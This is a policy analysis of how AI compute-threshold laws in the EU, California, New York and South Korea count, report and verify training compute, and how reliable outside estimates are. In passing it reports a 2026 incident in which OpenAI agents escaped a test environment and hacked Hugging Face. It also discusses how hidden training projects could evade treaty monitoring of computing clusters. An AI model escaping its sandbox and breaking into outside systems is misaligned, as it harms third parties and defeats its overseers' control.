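Chip sales and power data show how fast the industry's total computing power is growing, whether electricity is likely to limit it, and roughly how large a training run a company could attempt, but not how a company divides its chips between training, experiments and customers. If OpenAI raised the share of its research compute used for final training runs from about a tenth to a fifth, the compute for those runs would double without any more chips, and a forecaster who relied on chip sales would wrongly attribute the resulting gains to better algorithms.

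## How do compute-threshold laws find out what a model used?

The European Union makes companies report the training compute of their largest models to the European Commission, so the Commission should hold figures that forecasters can only estimate, but it does not publish them. California and New York also regulate AI by training compute, but developers there work out for themselves whether a model is above the threshold and do not have to report the compute to the state.

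| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Does the developer report a compute total? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 1e25 | Yes, to the European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked in 2025) | 1e26 | No, but it reported training plans and large computing clusters | None in the order |
| California, SB 53 | 1e26 | No | $1 million per violation |
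| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 1e26 | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 1e26 | No, but it reports on its risk management | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

### The EU's two thresholds

The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. A provider is usually the company that develops a model and offers it in the EU. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models qualify. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 1e23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A narrow model, such as one that only transcribes speech, does not qualify even at 1e24 FLOP. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act definitively,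 but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The Commission chose 1e23 FLOP as the typical compute for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data, but compute and parameters are only loosely related. In the Commission's own examples, a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens is above the threshold at 1.3e23 FLOP, while one with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens is below it at 7.5e22 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports at least 324 models that had probably passed 1e23 FLOP by May 2025.

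Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test those models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Under *Article 51* of the Act, a model is in this class if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP. About 30 public models had passed that level by April 2025, according to Epoch AI estimates that Kumar and Manning cite.

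The Act also requires the Commission to change the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. The text in force after the July 2026 amendments still sets it at 1e25, but the Commission's page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the figure as under review.

### What a company must tell the Commission

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Providers usually learn this before the model passes the threshold. Developers reserve chips before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pretraining begins. For example, a company that plans to run 16,000 H100s for three months in 16-bit at 40 percent utilization can calculate in advance that the run will take about 5e25 FLOP. It would then have two weeks to notify the Commission,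 even though the run would not pass the 1e25 threshold until about its eighteenth day.

The notification must give the compute in FLOP to two significant figures and describe how the company estimated it, including any approximations. One significant figure is enough for Stanford's transparency index.

A provider whose estimate falls below 1e25 has to keep counting the model's compute. The European Commission treats everything the same provider does to a model after pretraining starts, before or after release, as part of one model's life. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 would therefore be one model with one running total, and Epoch AI also counts them as one. The rule can be hard for outside researchers to apply, because companies rarely say which models share a base. AIAL considers whether OpenAI's Sol might be built on its Luna in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*,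 and decides to treat such cases as separate models in future.

A provider can also contest the classification when it notifies the Commission. It must show that the model is not among the most advanced, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. Planned or existing safeguards don't count as a reason. The stricter duties apply while the Commission decides. The guidelines strongly advise the provider to include the number of parameters, the number of training examples and benchmark results, so a provider that contested would probably give the Commission all three measures of scale.

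The Act compares a model with the best models that exist, so how advanced it has to be will change over time. The provider of a model slightly above 1e25 FLOP therefore has a better case for exemption in 2026 than it would have had in 2023. The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

Companies whose models were trained with less than 1e25 FLOP do not have to notify anyone, but most must still record the compute they used. The annex reproduced in *AI Act Documents* requires the technical documentation for any general-purpose model to include its training compute ("e.g. number of floating point operations"), training time and energy use. The company has to hand this over only if the Commission's AI Office asks for it. Free, open-source models, whose scale outsiders can already estimate best, are exempt from this duty unless they carry systemic risk.

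The duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release. 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, calls this a structural gap, since some of the summer's most serious incidents involved models that companies were still testing. The guidelines narrow the gap by requiring a company that intends to release a model to notify the Commission before training ends, and by counting internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others. A company could still argue that the definition excludes a model its own researchers use, like the unreleased one that leads Anthropic's internal index.

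### How the Commission wants companies to count

Companies may calculate their compute from the hardware or by counting operations, as outsiders do, but companies know the inputs. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, the only known input is that a model took 370,000 H100-hours. The Commission assumes 50 percent utilization and gets 6.5e23 FLOP. At 40 percent it would be 5.3e23 FLOP, and the developer could check its own logs to see which was right.

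Developers of dense models can count operations with the guidelines' rule of six, which uses the total number of parameters. Developers of mixture-of-experts models can't use the rule in that form, because only the active parameters should count. They have to follow the guidelines' more general instruction to multiply the number of training passes by the operations in each pass.

The guidelines also appear to misstate when the rule of six is accurate. The rule leaves out the compute used for attention. According to the 2020 scaling-law paper that the guidelines cite, this compute is small as long as the text is much shorter than 12 times the model's width. For Llama 3.1 405B, that limit is about 197,000 tokens. The guidelines use the number of parameters instead of the width, so a model with a billion parameters would pass the test on texts of up to 12 billion tokens, and the test would exclude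 almost nothing. A company training on very long texts could therefore follow the guidelines and still report too little compute.

Any method is acceptable if the company judges its estimate to be accurate "within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". The Commission allows this because companies must often estimate before they have finished training. A company that reports 2.0e25 FLOP may therefore have used between 1.4e25 and 2.6e25. Near the threshold, the margin can affect which side a model's estimate falls on. If the true figure is exactly 1e25, an acceptable estimate could be between 7.7e24 and 1.4e25. The margin is still much tighter than the threefold error in Epoch AI's best confidence grade.

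Deciding which compute to count is harder. Under the guidelines, companies should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines also cover particular cases.

| Use of compute | Counts towards 1e25? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including text the company discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
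| Training other models whose parameters go into this one | Yes |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Evaluations and safety tests | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The rule on discarded text can make a large difference to the total. Suppose the model in the earlier example, with 100 billion active parameters and 6e24 FLOP of pretraining, generates 10 trillion tokens, and the developer trains on the best trillion. Generating all 10 trillion takes 2e24 FLOP, which adds a third to the total. Counting only the trillion tokens kept would add about 3 percent. The guidelines do not mention the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, but the general rule should cover them for the same reason.

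The guidelines don't count the compute used to train a teacher model, although the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge said they count the original model's compute. They do count the compute used to run the teacher if its outputs are private. DeepSeek distils specialist models into the models it releases, and the specialists' own training need not count. By the rule of six, V4-Pro's pretraining is about 3e23 FLOP short of the threshold. If the specialists are the same size as V4-Pro, generating about 3 trillion private tokens with them would cross it, before counting any further training of V4-Pro.

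For merged models, the guidelines say to include the compute used to train the combined parameters. That most naturally means adding up the compute for all the merged models, as under the Frontier Model Forum's rules, rather than counting only the largest, as the Joint Research Centre had suggested.

These rules apply in full only when a company checks whether a model has systemic risk. For other general-purpose models, the count covers only compute that directly changed the parameters, so it leaves out compute used to generate synthetic data.

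### When one company modifies another's model

Many companies start from someone else's model and train it further. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a company normally becomes the provider of the new model only if its own training used more than a third as much compute as the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold is about 1.3e25 FLOP.

The guidelines set the limit as a share of the original model's training compute because further training on the same amount of text takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed limit would catch small changes to large models and miss large changes to small ones. When the Commission wrote the rule, it expected few modifications to reach one third of the original compute. Cursor's Composer 2 would have easily exceeded that limit, since the company says its further training used about three times as much compute as the original model's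 training.

The modifier may not know how much compute the original model took, because the first company kept it secret. If the modifier can't estimate the figure either, it must use a third of the legal threshold instead of a third of the original's compute. That is 3.3e24 FLOP for an original with systemic risk and 3.3e22 for any other. If the original actually took 1e26 FLOP, the secrecy would make the modifier a provider, with a provider's legal duties, after a tenth of the training that the normal rule allows.

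Once the company is a provider, its documentation needs to cover only the changes it made to the model, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But if the original model had systemic risk, the company also takes on the stricter duties for the new model and must send the Commission its own notification with a FLOP figure.

### What the public gets to see

None of these compute figures has to become public. The Act requires the Commission to keep confidential what it learns through supervision, to protect trade secrets and public safety. Companies that build on a model receive documentation about its architecture and parameters, but the Commission's description of that documentation does not mention training compute. The public gets a summary of the training content. AIAL found that 20 of these summaries were missing when enforcement began in August 2026, and it could find only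 one from a Chinese company, MiniMax.

The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to trade-secret protection. It does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a list of more than 180 organisations that had signed a code on labelling AI content, but did not mention a list of models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), citing the German news site heise, reports that in September the Commission would not say which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU.

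A list would be of limited help to outsiders because it would name the models without giving their compute. It could also include models that used less than 1e25 FLOP but qualified because of their capabilities. But for a model like V4-Pro, whose estimated compute is almost exactly at the threshold, being listed, or staying off the list for a long time, would be useful evidence about which side it falls on. Without a list, AIAL's researchers have to judge whether a model carries systemic risk by its size and how advanced it seems.

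### What if a company does not report?

The Commission can put a model in the systemic-risk class itself. If it learns of a model whose provider failed to notify it as required, it can designate the model, and the stricter duties apply from the date the model met the condition. It can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, even if its compute is below 1e25 or unknown. The duties then begin when the Commission informs the provider, who can ask for a reassessment after six months. A panel of 60 independent experts can alert the Commission to models it should consider.

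Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand information, test models, order companies to reduce risks and take a model off the market. Under Article 101, it can fine a company for breaking the Act's rules, including the duty to notify, and for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request. The fine can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. The company has a right to be heard first, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

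The AI Office prefers to begin with technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these talks as "a first tool of choice" and says formal powers are reserved for cases where the talks are not enough. It also says the AI Office has been receiving information from providers since 2025.

On August 29, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information to several providers of the most advanced models. According to 虎嗅网, more than 30 companies received one, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though the Commission did not publish the full list. The requests concerned systemic risk and followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. It is not publicly known whether the AI Office asked about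 compute. An employee who knew that a company had understated its compute could also report it through the Commission's confidential whistleblower channel.

Companies have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act. These include many of the models that outsiders have tried hardest to measure, such as GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4. The Commission should already have figures for later models above 1e25, such as GPT-5, if their makers followed the rules.

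### The American order and the state laws

The 1e26 threshold in American law comes from the executive order on AI that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to tell the federal government about any current or planned training run that would use more than 1e26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 1e23. Companies also had to report how they protected the training and the model's parameters, and the results of their safety tests. The order did not list the exact compute total among the items to report.

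It did require anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 1e20 operations per second to report its location and computing power. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit, which could perform 1e26 operations in about a month at 40 percent utilization. Officials could have compared these reports with what companies told them about training.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed turning this into a quarterly report, but it never adopted a final rule. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 1e26, came out the following month, so the duty ended just before the first known release it was designed to cover.

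Another federal rule from January 2025, the AI Diffusion Framework, used the same threshold to decide which models needed export controls. Kumar and Manning wrote their forecast partly to show how many models the framework would cover. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the framework.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 1e26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change the developer makes. The law doesn't specify how to calculate the total, how much error is allowed, or how to treat synthetic data or distillation. It covers a developer that intends to use that much compute as soon as training starts.

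Most of the duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model before they release it. The report must cover, among other things, the model's intended uses and the results of risk assessments, but it doesn't have to state how much compute the model used. Companies must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks of using these models internally. They may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but must explain in general terms what they removed and keep the full version for five years. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

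The state therefore learns that a company considers a model to be above 1e26, but not by how much. If a company decides that a model is below the threshold, it doesn't have to tell the state. If Anthropic's statement about its 2026 Claude models is right, most of them are below the threshold, so SB 53's duties for each new frontier model don't cover them. Many of them would probably be above the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower. Outsiders can't infer from a published safety report that a model is above 1e26, because companies also publish such reports voluntarily.

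New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and a similar revenue limit. Companies there must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but they do not have to report a FLOP total. Illinois's SB 315 sets its threshold at or near the same level. 虎嗅网 notes that the Illinois law names development among the activities that bring a company under it, while the main disclosure duties in both California and Illinois still begin when a company deploys a model. Illinois also requires annual third-party audits. An auditor would have a reason to ask for compute records, because the amount of compute used determines which models the law covers.

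### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It applies two requirements to AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a threshold set by decree. Companies must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and they must have a process for responding to accidents. The decree sets the threshold at 1e26 FLOP and adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how widely it could affect people.

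Companies must send the results of this work to the Minister of Science and ICT. Like New York and California, the government therefore learns which companies consider themselves covered, and it also receives an account of what they did about the risks. But the Act does not require the submission to include the compute total. The fine of up to 30 million won is for ignoring a government order to correct a violation, so a company that miscounted its compute would first get a chance to correct the error. The government also said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

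## Can a threshold be enforced on estimates alone?

How accurate an estimate has to be depends on who has the real figure. In the EU, companies must report their compute totals to the European Commission, so an outside estimate only has to be accurate enough to give the Commission a reason to ask questions. In California and New York, each developer decides whether its model is above 1e26 FLOP, and reports nothing if it decides the model is below that. Unless an employee speaks up, an outside estimate is then the only check on the developer's calculation. If a government or company trains a model in secret, outsiders may not even have the data to make an estimate.

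### How often would an estimate be wrong?

Suppose outsiders estimate that a model took 5e25 FLOP, half of a 1e26 threshold. Errors in compute estimates multiply, so a figure is about as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. A simple way to represent this is to assume that the logarithm of the true value follows a bell curve centred on the logarithm of the estimate. If the 90 percent interval extends by a factor of f in each direction, then:

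chance of being above the threshold = 1 − Φ(1.645 × log(threshold ÷ estimate) ÷ log f)

Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations, and a 90 percent interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to either side of the centre. With a threefold error, the threshold is 1.04 standard deviations above the estimate, and about 15 percent of the curve lies above the threshold. The table gives the results for Epoch AI's three confidence grades.

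| Error in either direction | Chance that a model estimated at 5e25 is above 1e26 | 95 percent sure to be below 1e26 if the estimate is at most | 95 percent sure to be above 1e26 if the estimate is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (Confident) | 15 percent | 3.3e25 | 3e26 |
| 10-fold (Likely) | 31 percent | 1e25 | 1e27 |
| 31-fold (Speculative) | 37 percent | 3.2e24 | 3.1e27 |

The last two columns follow from the intervals, which leave a 5 percent chance of error on each side. If an estimate falls between those two values, a regulator can't be 95 percent sure which side of the threshold the model is on. For a Speculative estimate, this uncertain range starts at about the compute of DeepSeek-V3 and ends at nearly seven times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3, so it includes almost every leading model of the past two years.

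The true chances could be lower for two reasons. First, if outside estimates are typically twice too high, as some of those for Anthropic may have been, the chances fall from 15, 31 and 37 percent to about 2, 16 and 25 percent. Second, very large models are rare. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning counted about 30 public models above 1e25 FLOP and only two above 1e26, so a model estimated at just under 1e26 was more likely to be overestimated than underestimated. However, those counts depended on the same kind of estimates.

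A regulator could hardly fine a company because of a 31 percent chance that its model was above the threshold. But if it ignored every model with similar odds, nearly a third of the models it ignored would be above the threshold. The estimate is much more useful for deciding which companies to ask for their records.

### What can a public list settle?

The mid-2025 version of Epoch AI's list includes 33 models that Epoch AI estimates took at least 1e25 FLOP to train, the EU's threshold. Epoch AI identifies another 22 that are probably below the threshold but might exceed it. For eight of the 33, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gives no figure and bases its judgment on the model's performance and the developer's resources.

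The other 25 have both a figure and a grade. If the list's grades (high-precision, low-precision and speculative) stand for errors of 3-fold, 10-fold and 31-fold, only four models have at least a 95 percent chance of being above 1e25: Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Behemoth, Grok-2 and Grok-3. Grok-2 only just qualifies, and the parameters xAI released later suggest that its estimate was too high. Behemoth's figure was preliminary because Meta was still training the model at the time.

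Summing the formula's probabilities across all 25 models gives about 19 that are above the threshold and six that are not. This probably overstates the errors, since Epoch AI's grades are broad. Some of the 22 doubtful models could also be above the threshold, which would partly offset the six. The total may therefore be roughly right even if several models are misclassified. That is accurate enough for a forecaster who wants to know how many large models exist, but a regulator has to know which ones they are.

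The list also depends on what outsiders can find. Epoch AI searched benchmark leaderboards, the most downloaded open models and recent releases from leading developers. That search can't find a model its developer has never mentioned. Outsiders know of Anthropic's three unreleased models only because the company included them in its loss chart, as 机器之心 reported.

The best test would be to compare Epoch AI's list with the Commission's, but the Commission does not appear to have published its list, and companies' notifications are confidential. The lists would differ even if both were accurate. Kumar and Manning point out that the AI Act doesn't apply to models available only outside the EU, such as in China. Epoch AI also lists o1 and o3 separately from GPT-4o, although the Commission would treat them as one model if OpenAI built them from the same pretraining run.

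### Does a 1e26 threshold still cover the leading models?

California's law may still cover Anthropic even though the company says most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 1e26 FLOP to train. Under the definitions quoted in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it trains, or starts to train, a single model above that threshold. If Mythos or Fable took more than 1e26 FLOP, as Vladimir Nesov thinks, Anthropic has to publish a safety framework.

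The duties for individual models don't apply to a model below the threshold, even if it is more capable than one above it. Kaplan thinks a frontier developer could keep every training run below 1e26. A company that did so would have neither kind of duty, however large its revenue.

A 2026 incident shows how hard it can be to tell what California's AI safety law covers. OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic blamed reliance on the 1e26 threshold. His explanation may be right, but he also acknowledged that Anthropic doesn't know how other companies train their models.

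The hack may also have fallen outside the law because it did too little harm. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill addresses catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A hack could do less harm than that however much compute the model took. OpenAI has not published how much compute its models took, so outsiders can't check McCandlish's explanation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which originally opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it.

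When Anthropic supported the California bill, it described 1e26 as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold to 1e25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. A lower threshold would make leading models easier to classify. A model estimated at 5e25 FLOP, with a tenfold error, has a 31 percent chance of being above 1e26 but an 87 percent chance of being above 1e25. Models close to 1e25, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would then be the difficult ones to classify, especially if their developers published less than DeepSeek does.

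### How can compute go unseen?

California's 1e26 FLOP threshold counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which outsiders find harder to estimate than pretraining. A model that took 7e25 FLOP to pretrain would exceed the threshold if later training used more than 43 percent as much compute as pretraining. The leading companies don't publish that ratio.

Test results can show that later training improved a model, but not how much compute that training took. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports a ten-point gain in capability from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet. That gain could have come from a small amount of well-designed reinforcement learning or a large amount of less efficient training.

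When a company reuses a base model, training compute accumulates across releases, and outsiders can't track the total. In the thread started by backslashN, Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more training, but the version number could equally belong to a new model. If a company pretrained a model with 7e25 FLOP and then released three updates that took 1.2e25 each, the third would bring the total to 1.06e26. Someone who thought each release was a separate model wouldn't add up the compute.

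Two companies can also split the training of a model. California's definition of a frontier developer appears to require that the developer itself used, or intends to use, more than 1e26 operations. If one company pretrained an open-weight model with 7e25 FLOP and another trained it further with 6e25, the result would be a frontier model trained with 1.3e26 FLOP in total. Under that reading, the model would not make either company a frontier developer.

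Distillation can make outsiders' estimates of training compute too high or too low. An estimate based on a student model's benchmark scores would probably be too high. One based on its parameters and training tokens would omit the compute the teacher model used to write the training text, which the EU counts if the text is private. A distilled model slightly above the EU threshold could therefore appear far above it by the first method and well below it by the second.

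These uncertainties make a threshold easier to avoid. A company could distil a model to keep its training compute low, move work into a category that the law does not count, or report the wrong total. To outsiders, all three could look like a real gain in efficiency. Anthropic seems unlikely to be avoiding California's threshold, since it is asking for one that would cover more of its models. But a company that did want to avoid the threshold could also say that it had used less than 1e26 FLOP, and outsiders would have no better way to check.

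### Do lower totals weaken a treaty?

A treaty to slow AI development would have to cover governments that might cheat, so it couldn't depend only on what they reported. Many proposals would monitor chips and data centres instead. On December 5, 2026, backslashN wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic's statement from the day before seemed like "really bad news" for such agreements.

backslashN's example was Plan A, a proposal that would make advances in training methods public. As backslashN describes it, this was supposed to be safe because monitors would watch every computing cluster large enough to make use of those methods. If a frontier model takes less than 1e26 FLOP, smaller clusters that nobody watches could become dangerous much sooner. backslashN thought this point might be close or already here, but hoped to have misunderstood the implications.

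At 40 percent utilization in 16-bit precision, 1e26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, which is about 32,500 chips for three months (using 47 megawatts) or about 11,000 chips for nine months (using 16 megawatts). Either site would be far smaller than the 946-megawatt Colossus 2, so inspectors would have many more places to look. Epoch AI's satellite method also works best on large sites with visible cooling equipment.

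Nesov replied that the effect on treaties depends on how much compute dangerous capabilities require, and that the smaller Claude models may not have them. If Nesov's guesses of 3e26 FLOP for Fable 5.0 and a threefold efficiency gain from newer methods are right, matching that model would still take about 1e26 FLOP, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. If dangerous capabilities require even more compute, a treaty could limit monitoring to larger clusters.

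Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, thought the main effect would be on how long a pause could last. If training a frontier model takes less compute than Plan A assumes, a secret project would be easier and could catch up sooner. If training methods are also easier to improve than Plan A assumes, the required compute would keep falling during the pause, and Plan A would force developers to share each improvement.

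This part of the worry seems the strongest because it doesn't depend on the exact compute of any Claude model. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a capability that takes 1e26 FLOP today would take 1.1e25 in two years, or about 3,600 H100s for three months. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, the same capability would take only about 325 chips. A real pause would probably slow these gains by limiting experiments. But a treaty that allowed research to continue would have to keep lowering the cluster size at which monitoring starts, and a limit of a few hundred chips would cover ordinary businesses and universities.

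The cost of one training run also understates the cost of inventing the methods behind it. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 1e26 FLOP costs about $140 million. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 70 times as much. Much of that went to serving customers, but some paid for the experiments that make efficient training possible. A secret project that had to repeat those experiments would need many more chips than one that could read the results, and so would be easier to find. This is why the publication of methods matters so much to Plan A.

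A hidden project would also need chips to run its model. A few copies might be enough to find flaws in software, but thousands of agents doing research around the clock would need a much larger cluster. Monitoring that failed to stop the training could therefore still limit what the developer did with the model.

### The case for making companies report

Companies have records of the chip-hours, utilization, active parameters and token counts that outsiders can only guess. A regulator with those records could calculate a model's compute in two ways and compare the results, which differed by about 19 percent for Llama 3.1 405B. With an error of that size, a model estimated at 5e25 FLOP would almost certainly be below 1e26. Only models estimated at roughly 8e25 to 1.2e26 would need a closer look, whereas at Epoch AI's middle grade the uncertain range runs from 1e25 to 1e27.

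*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, makes the general argument for this approach. Frontier companies have much of the technical expertise, so lawmakers trust them to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies have the power to check their claims. Compute suits this arrangement better than many safety questions do, because companies log chip-hours, while experts may disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

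Lying about compute would also be difficult. Engineers, finance staff and managers all see parts of the total, and a false figure would have to match contracts, invoices and electricity bills. A company that rents its chips can't change its cloud provider's records, which show how many chip-hours it used, though not necessarily for which model. Google and xAI train on their own machines, so this independent check isn't available for them.

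Lawmakers have considered using both executives and data-centre operators as checks. The California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an early draft of a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required a yearly certificate of compliance, signed under penalty of perjury by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. It would also have placed duties on operators of computing clusters. Under another version, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a fine-tuned model would have been covered only if it passed a compute threshold and the compute cost more than $10 million at average market prices. The developer would have assessed that cost itself, but an auditor could have compared it with invoices.

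Penalties have to be large enough to deter violations. The EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be $900 million for a company with turnover of $30 billion. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 1 percent of the cost of a 1e26 FLOP training run. If a company thought it had a one in ten chance of being caught, its expected fine for one violation would be at most $100,000, and it might worry more about the damage to its reputation.

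Whistleblowers are probably the best protection against a company that deliberately understates its compute total, because an outsider can't know which records are missing. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the California law narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who schedules training runs may know the total without having the kind of job the law protects.

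The public will learn little from the employees' reports. The law exempts them from public records requests, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. From January 2027, the state's Attorney General must publish a yearly report on them, but it can include only anonymous, combined information. Outsiders may be able to tell from it whether employees are using the system, but they won't be able to correct an estimate for a particular model.

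Someone also needs to check self-reported figures. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from the governor of California, describes two recent laws that could help. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. If such an auditor could see a company's training logs, it could confirm whether a model was above the threshold without publishing the compute total.

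Outside estimates would still help a regulator decide where to look. With estimates at Epoch AI's middle confidence grade, a regulator enforcing a 1e26 threshold might ask about every model estimated above 1e25. There were about 30 such public models in April 2025, a manageable number of inquiries, but Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 by the end of 2028. The regulator would also need a way to find models missing from public lists, such as requiring developers to report large training runs before they begin.

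California could still change its definition. The Department of Technology must recommend whether to update it, first by January 1, 2027, and then every year, under Business and Professions Code section 22757.14. The department has to consider how easily people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. Outsiders can already do this fairly well for open-weight models with published token counts, but they would need the developer's records for a closed model estimated at 5e25 FLOP.

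## What forms of disclosure, or substitutes for it, have been proposed?

Some proposals would give the public or a regulator a training compute figure for each model. Others would show how a company divides its computing power among different kinds of work. A third group would base legal duties on something other than training compute.

| Proposal | What it reveals | To whom | Who checks it | Mainly useful to |
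|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published FLOP total | Training compute of each model | Everyone | Nobody, unless a law adds an auditor | Forecasters and regulators |
| Confidential report, published late or in bands | Exact total; later or roughly to the public | A regulator first | The regulator | Regulators, and forecasters to some extent |
| Published shares of compute | How a company divides its computing power | Everyone | The company, perhaps with outside evaluators | Forecasters |
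| Audited job logs | Every job; only the shares to the public | An auditor first | The auditor | Forecasters and regulators |
| Trigger based on the developer | Revenue or research spending | A regulator | Financial auditors | Regulators |
| Trigger based on capability | Test results | A regulator, and often the public | Whoever runs the tests | Regulators |

### A published total for each model

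In December 2026, Bachler and his co-authors proposed requiring companies to publish the compute used to train each of their models. Ritchie writes that companies could do this immediately, whereas they can say they need time to set up public reporting of security incidents.

Kevin Lacker, a reader who commented on Ritchie's article, objected that companies count FLOP in different ways. He added that an operation on an old A100 is not worth the same as one on NVIDIA's newer servers.

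Differences in how companies count training compute would matter less to forecasters than to regulators. If a model used 6e24 FLOP for pretraining, 1.2e24 for reinforcement learning and 2e24 for generating synthetic data, a company that counted only pretraining would report 6e24, while one that counted everything would report 9.2e24, about 1.5 times as much. That gap is smaller than the threefold error allowed by Epoch AI's best confidence grade. Merged models can cause much larger disagreements, up to tenfold in the Joint Research Centre's example. Near a legal threshold, even a small difference can determine which duties apply.

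Lacker's other point is easier to answer, because a multiplication is the same step on any chip if the numbers have the same format. Newer chips can use less precise formats, so a company would need to publish the format along with the total.

One response to the counting problem is a common standard. In 2025, Casper, Bailey and Schreier proposed seven principles for such a standard in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They wanted rules that are hard to game, that companies and countries would apply in the same way, and that would not discourage safety work. If safety tests counted towards a threshold, for instance, a company just below it would have a reason to run fewer of them. A standard could also require separate totals for pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, so that readers could add up the parts they needed and forecasters would get the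 breakdown they now lack.

A dishonest developer could leave out part of the compute or present an updated model as a new one with a small total. A total half the true figure would probably go unnoticed, because outside estimates are rarely accurate enough to contradict it. Even an honest company could leave its strongest models undisclosed if disclosure rules covered only released models.

Lying about the figures would be riskier if they were in financial filings. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, want the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to require different figures in those filings. When Anthropic filed to list its shares in October 2026, it did not report how many tokens its models processed for customers, or its revenue and cost per token. Oil and gas producers must report their output, average prices and production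 costs under common definitions. Strauss and O'Reilly propose the same for AI developers, starting with a common definition of a token.

These figures would help outsiders estimate model size without guessing how much of the price is profit, though they would not include training compute. If a company spent 20 cents to process a million input tokens on H100s at $2 an hour, with 8-bit precision and 40 percent utilization, the model would have about 140 billion active parameters. But a company-wide average would mix large and small models, and a company could keep it low by serving more customers with small ones.

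### Confidential reports, with something published later

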